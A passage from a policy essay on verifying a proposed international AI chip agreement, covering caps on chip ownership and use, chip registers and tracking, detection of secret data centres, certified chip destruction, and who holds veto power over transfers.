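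Remote users need their own limit. The 1999 agreement would have counted a ground weapon against its owner's national ceiling and against a "territorial ceiling" for the country where it stood. For chips, a third limit could apply to whoever used them. If a Chinese company rented American-owned chips in Malaysia, the chips would count against the owner's limit, Malaysia's limit and the Chinese company's limit on use.

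A cap on both ownership and use would stop donors from exceeding the limit by renting back chips they had given away. A company capped at 20,000 H100-equivalents could give away 10,000, but it could not then rent them while using 20,000 of its own. The limit on use would have to apply each month, not as an annual average.

The draft does not count users in this way. It would let non-members rent chips in member countries, although inspectors would monitor how those chips were used. The commentary mentions a ban on such rentals only as an option. Koopmanschap and Barten find that just two of the eight proposals require data centres to check who their customers are.

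Verification would depend on the operators' records. Scher and Thiergart describe a method in which a data centre logs what its chips do and inspectors rerun samples of the work to check the log. The data centre then shows that too few hours of chip use remain unexplained for a forbidden training run. Both sides would have to trust the computers that rerun the samples, which would be difficult for rival governments. Even a perfect log would not reveal that one customer was secretly working for another.

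### What registers, tracking and inspection can establish

A register lists the chips that holders declare and lets inspectors recognise one that turns up in the wrong place, but it cannot reveal undeclared chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips, or about 78 per cent, to the company that owns them. It has identified the data centres that house just 15 per cent, although it looked only for large data centres. A treaty body with access to sales records should do better, but Koopmanschap and Barten think around a million chips might remain unaccounted for.

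Tracking works best for new chips. One company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced processors, and only three firms make the fast memory they need. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore think it technically feasible to track every new chip from the factory to a declared facility, though thieves could still take some in transit. This would not locate chips that have already been sold, which would make up the first surplus.

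Chips could also report their own location. A chip would answer signals from servers in known places, and the delay would show roughly where it was. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake the answer. Scher and colleagues expect it to take two to five years to develop versions that could resist a capable government.

Inspectors can start much sooner by counting the chips in a declared data centre, installing cameras and checking that nothing leaves. However, inspections of declared sites do not find secret ones. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) shows that early nuclear inspections concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Governments strengthened the system after Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite being inspected.

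Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that the smallest secret data centre investigators could realistically find would hold around 10,000 H100-equivalents, which use about 10 megawatts of power. Cooling equipment on that scale stands out in satellite images. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents has the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and 100 fit into a 12-metre shipping container. In one test, a program for spotting data centres in satellite images found all those above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. If the owner is trying to hide the site, even 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents might escape detection.

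Koopmanschap and Barten base the 10,000 figure on a single public study, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave out legal and commercial obstacles and the problem of how the United States and China would check each other. Scher and colleagues are not much more optimistic about small sites. Article V gives countries 120 days to register every cluster, but Scher and colleagues' own timetable allows two years for the smallest.

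The exchange is the crucial time to verify that a recipient destroys its old chips, because inspectors still know exactly where those chips are. Watching them being destroyed is much easier than looking for them afterwards. If a recipient claimed to have destroyed 10,000 A100s but hid them instead, a search might never find them, because their combined capacity is only about 3,155 H100-equivalents and they use less power than 10,000 H100s.

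### Intrusiveness, secrecy and power

For medium-sized training runs, the draft would require developers to show inspectors all the training code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors on site would both have to approve the run. These runs can be as small as 10²² operations, which 16 H100s could complete in about a week. With this much access, companies would fear for their trade secrets and governments would worry about spies.

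Baker argues that governments have accepted comparable intrusions before. Nearly all countries disclose the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapons were based. Baker roughly estimates that inspecting AI chips would cost no more than nuclear inspections. That estimate assumes engineers first develop ways to check chips without exposing what is on them. Baker also thought in 2023 that governments would not accept verification as costly for AI as for nuclear weapons, because they saw AI as less of a threat.

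Inspectors need to see hardware and serial numbers to enforce a capacity cap and the destruction of old chips. To enforce limits on use and on remote users, they need information about customers and their work. If companies or governments refuse to share that information, an agreement could still prevent most of the problems that cascading caused, but it could not stop donors from renting back the chips they gave away.

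The draft allows lighter inspections at sensitive sites, such as those of armies and intelligence agencies, which could also create a loophole. Donors might send their surplus chips there, much as the Soviet Union tried to exempt three divisions from the CFE limits by reassigning them to coastal defence. Caps and certified destruction would have to apply at these sites too, even if inspectors could not see what the chips were doing.

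The objection about power is harder to answer. The draft's governing council would at first consist of the United States and China. Either could veto the technical body's decisions, and so block a transfer between, say, India and Brazil. Countries that refused to join would have little legal access to new chips. Under the CFE Treaty, by contrast, a donor and recipient that stayed within the limits needed nobody's permission. Disputes went to a committee of all the parties, which decided by consensus.

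Scher and colleagues reply that an agreement has to reflect who controls the technology, and that the council could admit more members. That explains why the two powers would want a veto, but it doesn't show that they need one over every shipment. An agreement could make approval automatic if the recipient had room under its cap and inspectors had certified the destruction of any chips it had to retire. The two powers could not then stop a transfer to a recipient they distrusted for other reasons, unless they had written those reasons into the rules.
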